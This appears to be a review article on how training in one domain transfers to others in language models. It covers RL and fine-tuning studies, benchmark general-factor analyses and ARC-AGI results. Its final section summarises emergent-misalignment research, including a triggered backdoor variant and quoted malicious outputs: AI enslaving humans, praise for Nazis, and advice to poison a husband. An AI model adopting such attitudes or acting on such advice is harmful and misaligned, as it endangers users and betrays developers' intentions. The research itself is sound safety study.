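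One study found direct evidence that training narrows a model's choice of strategies. The researchers collected 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions, both before and after reinforcement learning, and used another language model to group the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. For one programming problem, the 16 answers before training used three strategies, and all 16 answers after training used binary search.

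### Why imitation can do more damage

The theory also predicts that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning have different effects when both strategies solve the training problem. Reinforcement learning rewards both, so in the theory it eventually leaves the original balance between them intact. Supervised fine-tuning rewards only the strategy in the example solution and drives use of the other towards zero. The model then does worse on tasks that need the other strategy.

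If so, the harm should depend on how closely the example solutions resemble what the model would write itself. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, a larger Qwen model wrote the solutions. Supervised fine-tuning on them lowered Gemma's scores on all 14 tasks outside the training domain and Qwen's on ten of them. The difference fits the prediction, though with only two models it could have other causes.

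Supervised fine-tuning on mathematics cut Qwen's score from 74.0% to 24.5% on WildGuardTest, which checks whether a model refuses requests it should refuse. The training examples were correct, unlike those that cause emergent misalignment. However, the test cut responses off at 4,096 tokens, which may have penalised a model that had learned to write long solutions. Both fine-tuned models scored 0.0% on a scientific knowledge test with the same limit.

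In Cheng and colleagues' study, the two methods also differed in learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. The rate was 50 times as high for supervised fine-tuning as for reinforcement learning, and the larger steps might have caused some of the forgetting. Qwen also learned more mathematics from the example solutions, reaching 63.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 33.1% after reinforcement learning. This larger gain can't fully explain the forgetting, since Huan and colleagues found similar damage from supervised fine-tuning when the two methods had improved mathematics by almost the same amount.

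Huan and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. Reinforcement learning changed token probabilities less than supervised fine-tuning did, and many of the tokens it affected were logical words such as "but" and "so". It also shifted the models' internal representations less on average. But on tasks that need little reasoning, the average shift was 36.9 after reinforcement learning and 38.2 after supervised fine-tuning on long solutions. Such a small difference can hardly explain the gap between their HaluEval scores, which were 40.7% and 2.3% respectively.

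In *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a finer test that scores calculation, listing cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and finding errors separately. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, models had fairly even scores across these skills. Supervised fine-tuning sharply improved one or two skills, often calculation or finding errors, while others fell below their starting level. Neither method's gains transferred much to tasks that need little reasoning, which suggests that the large gains Huan and colleagues found on some such tasks are not typical.

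### Logic puzzles with better controls

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) uses training data that contain no real-world facts. In each puzzle, the model reads statements and rules with invented words and chooses which of four conclusions follows. The simplest puzzles have only rules of the form "if Alice is A, then Alice is B". Harder ones add "and", "not", "or" and finally rules that apply to anyone.

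Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on logic puzzles and measured its average accuracy on eight tests of mathematics and science. Puzzles that used the simplest logic raised the average from 49.4% to at most 52.0%, even when a solution needed 96 steps of reasoning. Puzzles that used the richest logic raised it to 60.1%. After about 100 training steps on each, the gains were 2.3 points for the simplest logic and 6.3 for the richest. They conclude that the kind of puzzle matters as well as the amount of training.

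They then trained other copies on the same puzzles with different rewards or methods. The controls used a medium difficulty of the richest logic.

| Training | New logic puzzles | Average of eight other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 49.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for correct answers | 90.3% | 55.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for format only | 37.4% | 49.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, random reward | 32.2% | 48.1% |
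| Supervised fine-tuning on correct proofs | 97.3% | 24.1% |

The reward for format had no effect on the other tests, so learning to wrap an answer in the right tags does not explain this gain. Exposure to the puzzles does not explain it either, because the copy with random rewards was trained on them too, without the same gain. Huan and colleagues' experiment had no such controls, so this experiment is better evidence that learning to solve one kind of problem can help with another.

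Supervised fine-tuning produced the model that was best at logic but worst at general tasks. Its score on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, fell from 83.9% to 57.7%. But the example proofs used to train it came from a search program and were very short. Its answers contained about seven facts each, compared with about 50 for the reinforcement-learning model. A model that has learned to answer in a few lines will struggle with competition mathematics even if it knows the material, so longer examples might do less harm.

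Response length also complicates the positive result. The average response grew from 1,700 to 5,600 tokens when the model was rewarded for correct answers, but became shorter under the two control rewards. The researchers had switched off Qwen3-4B's long-reasoning mode, so training on hard logic puzzles may partly have taught the model to reason at length again. Rewarding length alone would have been a useful control.

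### Agents in unfamiliar environments

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, getting new information after each one. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one of four text-based environments at a time and tested it in the other three. The environments were a household, an online shop, a science laboratory, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box across a grid. The table shows success rates for models that were first given some supervised fine-tuning, because without it the model could do almost nothing in the laboratory.

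| Training environment | Household | Shop | Sokoban | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| Household | – | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Shop | 17.0% | – | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | – | 13.0% |
| Laboratory | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | – |

All twelve results are below the starting model's. The result that drew attention is in the last column, where training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, left the model better at laboratory tasks than training on household tasks did, even though the household tasks closely resemble the laboratory ones. Sokoban training did less harm to laboratory skills, but it didn't improve them.

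Even this advantage depended on the amount of training. The Sokoban model had improved much less in its own environment than the household model had. When Liu and colleagues doubled the Sokoban model's training, its improvement slightly exceeded the household model's, but its laboratory score fell to 9.7%. Its shop score held up at 36.9%, so part of the advantage remained.

Liu and colleagues suggest that an environment is better for training when the model has a lot of information to read at each step and a long sequence of steps to plan. Sokoban and the laboratory have both properties. The shop has long descriptions but needs less planning, and the household has short descriptions. With four environments and two explanations, this pattern could easily arise by chance, so the researchers tested the role of information directly. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant text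 to what the model saw, such as a sentence about a household monitor that shows a shopping page. After training in the shop with this added text, the model scored 25.8% in the household, compared with 17.0% without it, and 15.5% in the laboratory, compared with 13.8%. Most scores in the other environments improved or stayed about the same, though only the 25.8% household score exceeded the starting model's.

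Written reasoning had a larger effect. When the household model trained and acted without writing out its thoughts, it still learned the household tasks well, but its success rate in the shop fell from 30.5% to 1.0%. The Sokoban model learned Sokoban better without reasoning but did worse in all three other environments. A model that acts without reasoning may pick up habits that suit only one environment.

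*Qwen-AgentWorld*, published by Alibaba's Qwen Team in June 2026, reported positive transfer, but for a different skill. The team trained a model to predict how an environment will respond to an action, such as what text a computer terminal will print after a command. An AI judge compared each prediction with the real response and scored it out of 100. Reinforcement learning on terminal sessions alone raised the terminal score from 32.8 to 47.0. It also raised the scores for software engineering from 52.0 to 63.5, web search from 20.2 to 32.0, and calls to outside tools from 53.5 to 58.5.

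Terminal sessions and software engineering have much in common, such as how files change and how errors spread. The improvement in web search is harder to explain, because terminal sessions can teach a model little about what web pages contain. The gains also appeared within the first ten training steps. The model had not been trained on this kind of prediction before, so it may have quickly learned what a good prediction looks like and then applied knowledge it already had.

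In a separate experiment, researchers trained a model to predict single responses in several environments, without using tools, and then tested it on real tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where an agent completes jobs in a terminal, its success rate rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. Its score on BFCL v4, a test of function calls that the prediction training did not cover, rose from 62.3% to 71.3%. In one job, the trained model correctly predicted that a mail server would reject a message before reading the setting the model had planned to change, and the model changed a different setting instead. These results suggest that learning to predict can help a model act. However, the experiment compared the model with itself before this training, so reinforcement learning on another hard task might have helped as well.

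### One-way transfer and the order of training

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Domains Interact* that transfer between domains was unequal in the two directions. We might expect it to be roughly equal if shared structure alone determined transfer. They used reinforcement learning to train a base model with 4 billion weights on 5,000 problems from one of four domains. The logic problems were "knights and knaves" puzzles, about who is lying and who is telling the truth. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

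| Training domain | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training the model on logic improved its mathematics almost as much as training it on mathematics did, but training on mathematics did little to improve its logic. Its science score rose from around 10% to 19.6% after training on mathematics and to 21.5% after training on logic. The science test has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. Because both scores are still below that, the gains may show only that the model had begun to answer with one of the four options more often.

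Yang and colleagues also trained models on two domains in turn. With mathematics first and science second, the final scores were 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science, slightly better than after training on either alone. In the opposite order, they were 77.8% and 25.4%, and the science score was again close to guessing. Mathematics problems ask for a number or an expression instead of a letter, so training on them second may have disrupted how the model answered multiple-choice questions. But the change in answer format less easily explains why mathematics training was less effective after science training.

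Logic and science interfered with each other in a different way. A model trained only on logic scored 88.1% on the logic test. Adding science training afterwards lowered this to 83.0%, and adding it beforehand lowered it to 80.5%. Mixing mathematics, science and logic problems throughout training instead raised the logic score to 95.4%, with 40.0% on science. Training on the same three domains in sequence (science, then mathematics, then logic) gave only 63.8% on logic and 27.0% on science. The interference therefore depends partly on whether the model keeps solving one kind of problem while it learns another, and not only on the content of the domains.

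Earlier supervised fine-tuning on a task can also protect that skill when the model later trains on another task. Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on Sokoban cut success in the shop from 34.4% to 15.0% in a model without fine-tuning, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% in one fine-tuned on the shop but not on Sokoban. Reinforcement learning in the shop left Sokoban skill unchanged in the model without fine-tuning and reduced it by about a third in the fine-tuned model.

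### New skill or released skill?

Knights and knaves puzzles contain no geometry and little algebra, so Yang and colleagues' model must have had much of the ability it needed to score 60.6% on mathematics problems before it was trained on the puzzles. Yang and colleagues suggest that pretraining included plenty of mathematics, less science, and few logic problems or puzzles. Training in almost any domain could then help the model use the mathematics it already knew, while it would have to learn logic from logic problems. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the direction of the transfer better than similarity between the domains does.

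One way to look for hidden skill in the starting model is to give it many attempts at each problem. On a single attempt at AIME 2024, Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model was right 15.7% of the time before reinforcement learning and 33.5% afterwards. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, it solved 27 of the 30 before training and 25 afterwards. On this test, training made the model more reliable without increasing the number of problems it could solve. However, success within 1,024 attempts is weak evidence of skill, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and that many random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

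The results were the opposite on BoxNet, a planning task that the starting model almost always failed. Mathematics training raised success on one attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. The model may have learned a new skill, but training could also have made it use strategies it already had more often. If a model uses a successful strategy once in 5,000 attempts on average, it has a 19% chance of using it within 1,024 attempts. If training makes the strategy five times as common, that chance rises to 64%.

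The comparison of strategies has the same ambiguity. After reinforcement learning, 12.7% of Qwen's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in its 16 earlier answers to the same question. But a strategy the model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being absent from 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues' theory can't resolve this because it assumes a fixed library, which excludes new strategies.

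Wang and colleagues' results on logic puzzles are harder to explain as training drawing out skills the model already had from pretraining. Their model's accuracy rose from 34% to 90% on puzzles made of invented words, with rules that change every time. Training on longer proofs also let it solve proofs longer than any it had trained on, though its accuracy fell to the level of guessing at about three times the training length. So reinforcement learning can probably extend a skill by combining simpler steps, at least in logic. The gains in mathematics and science might still come from drawing out skills the model acquired in pretraining.

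If training on logic brings out a general habit, such as working in small steps and checking each one, then mathematics and logic share a way of working rather than a body of knowledge. Such a habit would help only in domains the model already knows something about. To test this, researchers could take an ordinary model and one pretrained without chemistry, and give both the same brief course in chemistry, followed by the same reinforcement learning on mathematics. If only the ordinary model then improved at chemistry, the mathematics training would have helped it use knowledge from pretraining. If both improved by similar amounts, something learned from mathematics would have carried over. None of the experiments here left a domain out of pretraining, so they can show that training in one domain changes performance in another, but not how much of the improvement comes from new learning.

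## Do AI systems have one general ability?

Researchers can also look for generality without training new models, by comparing the scores of many existing models on many tests. If one general ability explains success in different domains, a model that scores higher than others in mathematics should usually score higher in law and programming too. Leaderboards show this pattern, but it is much weaker evidence of transfer than it seems.

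### From test scores to a general factor

Here are invented scores for five models on three tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Law | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| E | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Each pair of tests has a correlation of 0.7, on a scale where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together. Principal component analysis summarizes such a table by rescaling the tests to the same average and spread, then finding the weighted sum of tests that varies most from model to model. This sum, called the first principal component, weights the three tests equally here, so it ranks the models by their average score. It accounts for 80% of the variation in the table. The other 20% consists of differences such as A's strength in programming and B's in law.

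If K tests all have the same positive correlation r with one another, the first component's share of the variation is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

The share is therefore largely another way of stating the average correlation.

Factor analysis separates what the tests have in common from what is peculiar to each. It treats a score as

score on test j = loading of test j × factor + a part specific to test j

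The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. In the example, a loading of 0.84 on every test reproduces the correlations, because 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.7. The factor accounts for 70% of the variation. The component accounts for 80% because it also includes some of the variation specific to each test. When a single factor or component accounts for much of the variation across many tests, researchers call it a general factor.

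The idea of a single general ability comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general intelligence, g, explains this. Researchers have since found these correlations in many populations. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) writes that the first component usually accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human scores. Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests might draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities, which would make the tests correlate even if no general ability existed.

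### How closely AI scores go together

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated rank correlations between 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.73. Pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, had a median of 0.79, and pairs from different categories 0.68. (The notes on method give these last two figures the other way round, presumably by mistake.)

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a July 2026 snapshot of configurations, each a single model at one level of reasoning effort. Across the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. The average rank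 correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, from which the formula above predicts 81%. Both studies took their scores from the same leaderboard, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, so the second is not fully independent confirmation of the first.

These shares are higher than those for people. A leaderboard mixes small, cheap models with the best in the world, and this wide range of ability raises the correlations between test scores. The higher shares therefore don't show that AI models are more general than people.

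The number of factors researchers find depends on the tests and on the rule for counting factors. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors. They kept factors that each explained more variation than a single test, up to a combined total of about 85%. Haznitrama and colleagues used a stricter rule, keeping only factors larger than random data would produce. Zhu's scores gave one factor under either rule, so the choice of tasks must matter too. Maimon and colleagues' tasks included summaries, dialogue and legal documents, and some of their factors cut across subjects. One factor grouped arithmetic with a test of faithful summaries, perhaps because both reward exactness.

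Zhu also tested how well a single number predicts a model's performance on something new. Zhu held out, one at a time, four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, such as jobs in a computer terminal, and predicted the scores on each from the other 11 benchmarks. A model's average on those 11 predicted 77% of the variation, and three factors predicted 81%. The extra four percentage points disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted worse overall. The average therefore gives a buyer most of the predictive information in the individual scores, but probably not all of it.

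### A second dimension

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half of the variance in scores across a broader set of benchmarks. The second component is barely larger than chance would produce, but it has a recognisable pattern, with positive weights on tests of long computer tasks and negative weights on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5.

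Epoch AI links this to Anthropic's focus on programming agents, which did not also make its models of that period exceptional at advanced mathematics. If one ability determined performance on every task, developers could not have produced models with such different strengths. The evidence is thin, though, because the dimension is so weak and researchers had to fill in many missing scores by averaging those of similar models.

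### Has the general factor declined?

Krakauer argues that the general factor in AI strengthened until early 2024 and has since weakened. Krakauer divided the models by release date and analysed each period separately, using four tests: one of general knowledge, one of programming and two of mathematics.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
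| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

According to Krakauer, developers in the second period all built larger models, which improved every skill at once. Later they added specialised reasoning and outside tools, which helped some skills more than others.

The last row is weak evidence for this. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so even unrelated scores on four tests would give a first component of around 60% on average. When Krakauer instead added the models to a single pool in order of release, the first component peaked at 95.5% and ended at 93.3%. The drop between the second and third periods is based on more models, but it may have another explanation. Average scores on a similar set of five tests rose from 59% to 80% between those periods. As models approach full marks,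 the real differences between them shrink and chance errors account for more of the remaining variation in scores, which lowers correlations even if no model has specialised. Zhu's figure of 79.4%, from harder tests and models available in mid-2026, also suggests that the general factor still exists.

Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is that subtracting the general factor (the first component) turned seven of the ten correlations among five tests negative, with an average of −0.24. But this subtraction produces negative correlations automatically. If five tests all correlate equally, what remains after the subtraction correlates at exactly −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), so there may be narrower abilities beneath the general one,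 though the sample was only 19 models.

### Removing release date and model size

Suppose that models A, B and C in the invented table came out in 2023, and D and E in 2025. Among the three older models, each pair of tests has a correlation of −0.5. The correlations in the full table are positive because D and E did better than the older models on every test. Epoch AI warns about the same effect in real data. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

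To correct for this, researchers fit a trend to the scores on each test and keep only each model's distance above or below it. Krakauer and Zhu fit the trend against release date. Kearns (2025) fit it against the number of weights in each model, using 19 reasoning tasks from a leaderboard of open models, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

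| Study | What the correction removes | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of the variance that tests have in common | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns | Number of weights | Average rank correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |

A general factor remains in every case, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. Zhu's 95% interval runs from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5. Keeping only one configuration of each model increased the estimated reduction from 15 points to 24.

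Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for model size, and that researchers who treat it as general intelligence are measuring a design choice. Size does matter, but it predicted only 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns then built a statistical model that included size. The dominant factor had held 72% of the common variance, but the new model produced two factors with 41% and 36%. A version without size produced nearly the same split, with factors of 41%, 37% and 14%. That version differed from the original analysis only in rescaling the scores to allow for guessing at the bottom and a ceiling at the top, so the rescaling seems to have broken up the factor. A similar rescaling of Zhu's data had the opposite effect and raised the first factor's share to 91.8%. The share of variance attributed to a general factor therefore depends heavily on technical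 choices.

Subtracting the trend also removes some genuine ability, because newer models really are better, as Zhu acknowledges. And the corrections miss differences in data quality and in the money spent on training, which can exist even between two models with the same release date and number of weights.

### The same correlations without any transfer

Suppose several companies with different budgets each sell a product made of 12 separate networks, each trained only on its own domain, so that no transfer can occur. If a company's budget accounts for three-quarters of the variation in each network's score and luck accounts for the rest, any two tests have a correlation of 0.75. The first component then accounts for 77% of the variance, close to the 79.4% that Zhu found for real models.

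Transfer can also occur without changing the correlations. If training on mathematics added 20 points to every model's law score, the correlations between law and other scores would stay the same, because correlations depend only on differences between models.

Epoch AI describes two possibilities, a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In the deep world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both. Developers' heavy spending on training environments for particular industries is some evidence for the contingent world, but Epoch AI notes that such training might also transfer well. Experiments that change the training, such as reinforcement learning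 on mathematics, can distinguish the two worlds.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on something so unusual that developers would not have prepared for it, and checking whether the scores still follow the general factor. This is hard for outsiders to do because they don't know what the training data contained. Haznitrama and colleagues came close by adapting three exercises that neuropsychologists use on patients. Ten models' overall scores on these exercises correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks, as we would expect if a deep ability underlies both.

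The exception was the picture version of Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker sees a 3 × 3 grid of patterns and works out the missing one. Scores on it had a correlation of only 0.09 with the benchmark average, although with so few models the true figure could be much higher. The 2025 models generally did better with text than with pictures. In an exercise about searching boxes for hidden tokens, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the picture came with a written description that added no new information. People, by contrast, found the text version of the matrices harder.

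### Uneven abilities in late 2026

Models can be much worse at some subjects than others even when there is a strong general factor. In the invented table, subtracting 25 points from every law score would make all five models poor at law without changing any of the correlations.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of uneven ability. It proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about whether closed loops can cover every link of a network exactly twice. Yet OpenAI was "puzzled" by its low scores on a set of simple puzzle games, according to the company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The model also did poorly at AI research. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars,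 GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

Newer systems have gone further in mathematics. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* Ordinary paid work has proved harder. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

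Percentages from different tests are not on a common scale, so 41% on freelance projects could be a greater achievement than 90% on an easier test. A change in how models rank from one test to another is better evidence of uneven ability. GPT-6 Astra does about half as well as Claude Fable 5.2 on freelance projects, but slightly better on the puzzle games that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed at.

### ARC-AGI and unfamiliar problems

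Those games belong to ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks based on Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. The first two versions contain visual puzzles, each with its own rule to infer from a few examples. The third, launched in March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. All three are designed to require only basic prior knowledge, and people can solve every game in the third.

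The table gives recent scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, the leaderboard of the foundation that runs the tests.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |

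Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on the puzzles but 70 points apart on the games. A model that is good at inferring a rule from examples is evidently not always good at exploring an unfamiliar environment, even though the same designers made both tests and both assume the same basic knowledge.

The best models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very quickly. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two of the strongest models then available. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's memory management methods, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard version lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The other version also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses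 long histories. At low reasoning effort, switching from the standard version to the other raised Astra's score from 17.5% to 98.0% with the same weights. A benchmark score therefore reflects both the model and the software it runs with, and some of the unevenness between tests may come from the software.

Chollet accepts some of these aids, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He allows general settings that every customer can use, but not software that is built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format.

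Astra also learned the games efficiently, and efficiency is closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence than the number of games solved. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games it could finish. With its own memory methods, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Its notes described each game in a compact algebra of its own, with symbols for objects, positions and planned moves.

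These results are hard to reconcile with the foundation's earlier view. In January, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concluded that AI reasoning was still fundamentally limited to the knowledge covered in a model's training. A model that works out the rules of a new game in fewer moves than a person seems to be doing more than recalling. But its training may have included many similar games, and outsiders can't check whether it did.

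ARC Prize now calls Astra's performance "meaningful progress towards generalization" but not artificial general intelligence, because ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The foundation defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Chollet reviewed the assessment before publication.

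A very high score on unfamiliar puzzles does not require a system that can do much else. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the annual contest's version of ARC-AGI-2, with a best score of 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before. Their programs run offline, and the teams entered them to solve these puzzles, not to work in law or medicine.

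## Why can narrow training produce broad misbehaviour?

Bad behaviour, like skill, can spread between domains. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means in conflict with human values or intentions. *Nature* published a version of the study in January 2026.

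### The insecure-code experiment

The discovery was an accident, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). Betley's team had trained models on examples of risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of $100 over a certain $50, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. The team wanted to know whether a model trained on insecure code would show similar self-knowledge. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. Nothing in the data mentioned the flaws.

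The resulting model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40. Because of the alignment rating, the team asked the model about other subjects. Its answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazis, and advice to a user fed up with their husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze.

According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, the model wrote insecure code about 80% of the time but gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions only 20% of the time. On a larger set of questions, the rate was 5.9%. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

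Several comparisons helped narrow down the cause. The table combines accounts of them from Quanta Magazine and The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*.

| Fine-tuning data | Answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, without warning | Often malicious |
| Secure code for the same requests | Normal |
| Insecure code that the user requests for teaching | Normal |
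| Insecure code only when a trigger phrase appears | Malicious only with the trigger |
| Numbers such as 666 and 1488, with evil associations | Sometimes malicious |
| Compliance with harmful requests (a "jailbroken" model) | Much less often malicious |

The teaching data contained exactly the same answers as the insecure-code data, so insecure code alone does not produce the effect. The two datasets differed in what those answers implied about the assistant. An assistant that writes flawed code on request is being helpful, while one that hides flaws in code for an unsuspecting user is not. The insecure-code model also refused harmful requests much more often than the jailbroken model, which shows that a tendency to volunteer harm differs from a willingness to obey harmful requests.

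Before publication, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be. According to The Decoder, the researchers rated the actual results "highly surprising", especially the admiration for Hitler and the hostility to humans. This is good evidence that the field did not expect the effect, though it would be stronger if the researchers had forecast the results and been wrong.

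### Forcing a model to learn only the narrow rule

The insecure-code examples fit at least two rules, "write insecure code" and "be harmful in general", so which one the model learns depends on its inductive bias. Most people would call the narrow rule simpler because it changes less of the model's behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Anna Soligo, Ed Turner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the narrow rule is also simpler for the model.

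They used bad medical advice instead of code because it produces a stronger effect. To compare the two rules, they needed a model that had learned only the narrow one, which was hard to make. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not work. The model still became broadly misaligned when a sixth of the data was bad medical advice, and when the share was low enough to prevent this, it hardly learned to give bad medical advice.

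What worked was a penalty on changed behaviour elsewhere. During training, the researchers minimised

loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence from the original model on other subjects

The KL divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's token probabilities have moved from the original model's. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and λ sets how heavily any difference counts.

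| Training | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | About 60% | About 40% |
| Diluted 1:12 with good advice | Under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with the penalty | Up to 65% | 0% |

The last row shows that the model could learn the narrow rule, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain why it didn't learn that rule in ordinary training.

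If λ was too small, the model could score 0% on the general questions and still have learned broad misalignment in a weakened form. When the researchers multiplied the change in the weights by a factor greater than one, the misaligned answers came back. With a larger λ, scaling up the change did not bring them back, and the researchers used only models trained this way in their comparisons.

### Efficiency and stability

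Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared narrow and general solutions in three forms, all applied at layer 24 of a 48-layer model. The smallest was a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activity. The other two were adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to a model whose own weights stay fixed. One adapter had rank 1, so it could change the layer's output along only one direction, and the other had rank 32.

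The researchers call a solution efficient if it achieves a low loss with a small change to the model. To measure this, they scaled each solution up and down and recorded its loss on the medical training data at every size. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger change to reach their lowest loss, and even then their loss was higher than that of the general solutions. A model that had become harmful in general therefore imitated bad medical advice better than one that was harmful only about medicine.

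To measure stability, they replaced each solution x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) × x + ε × y

where y is random noise at right angles to x. If x and y have the same length, so does x′, and ε controls how much of it is noise. At ε = 0.6, for example, x′ contains 0.8 of the original and 0.6 of the noise. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one, in all three forms.

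They also started from the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training on bad medical advice. Both the steering vectors and the adapters moved back to the general solution, and the models became broadly misaligned. Adding the penalty to a general solution eventually produced a narrow one, but this result is less informative because the penalty was designed to push training that way.

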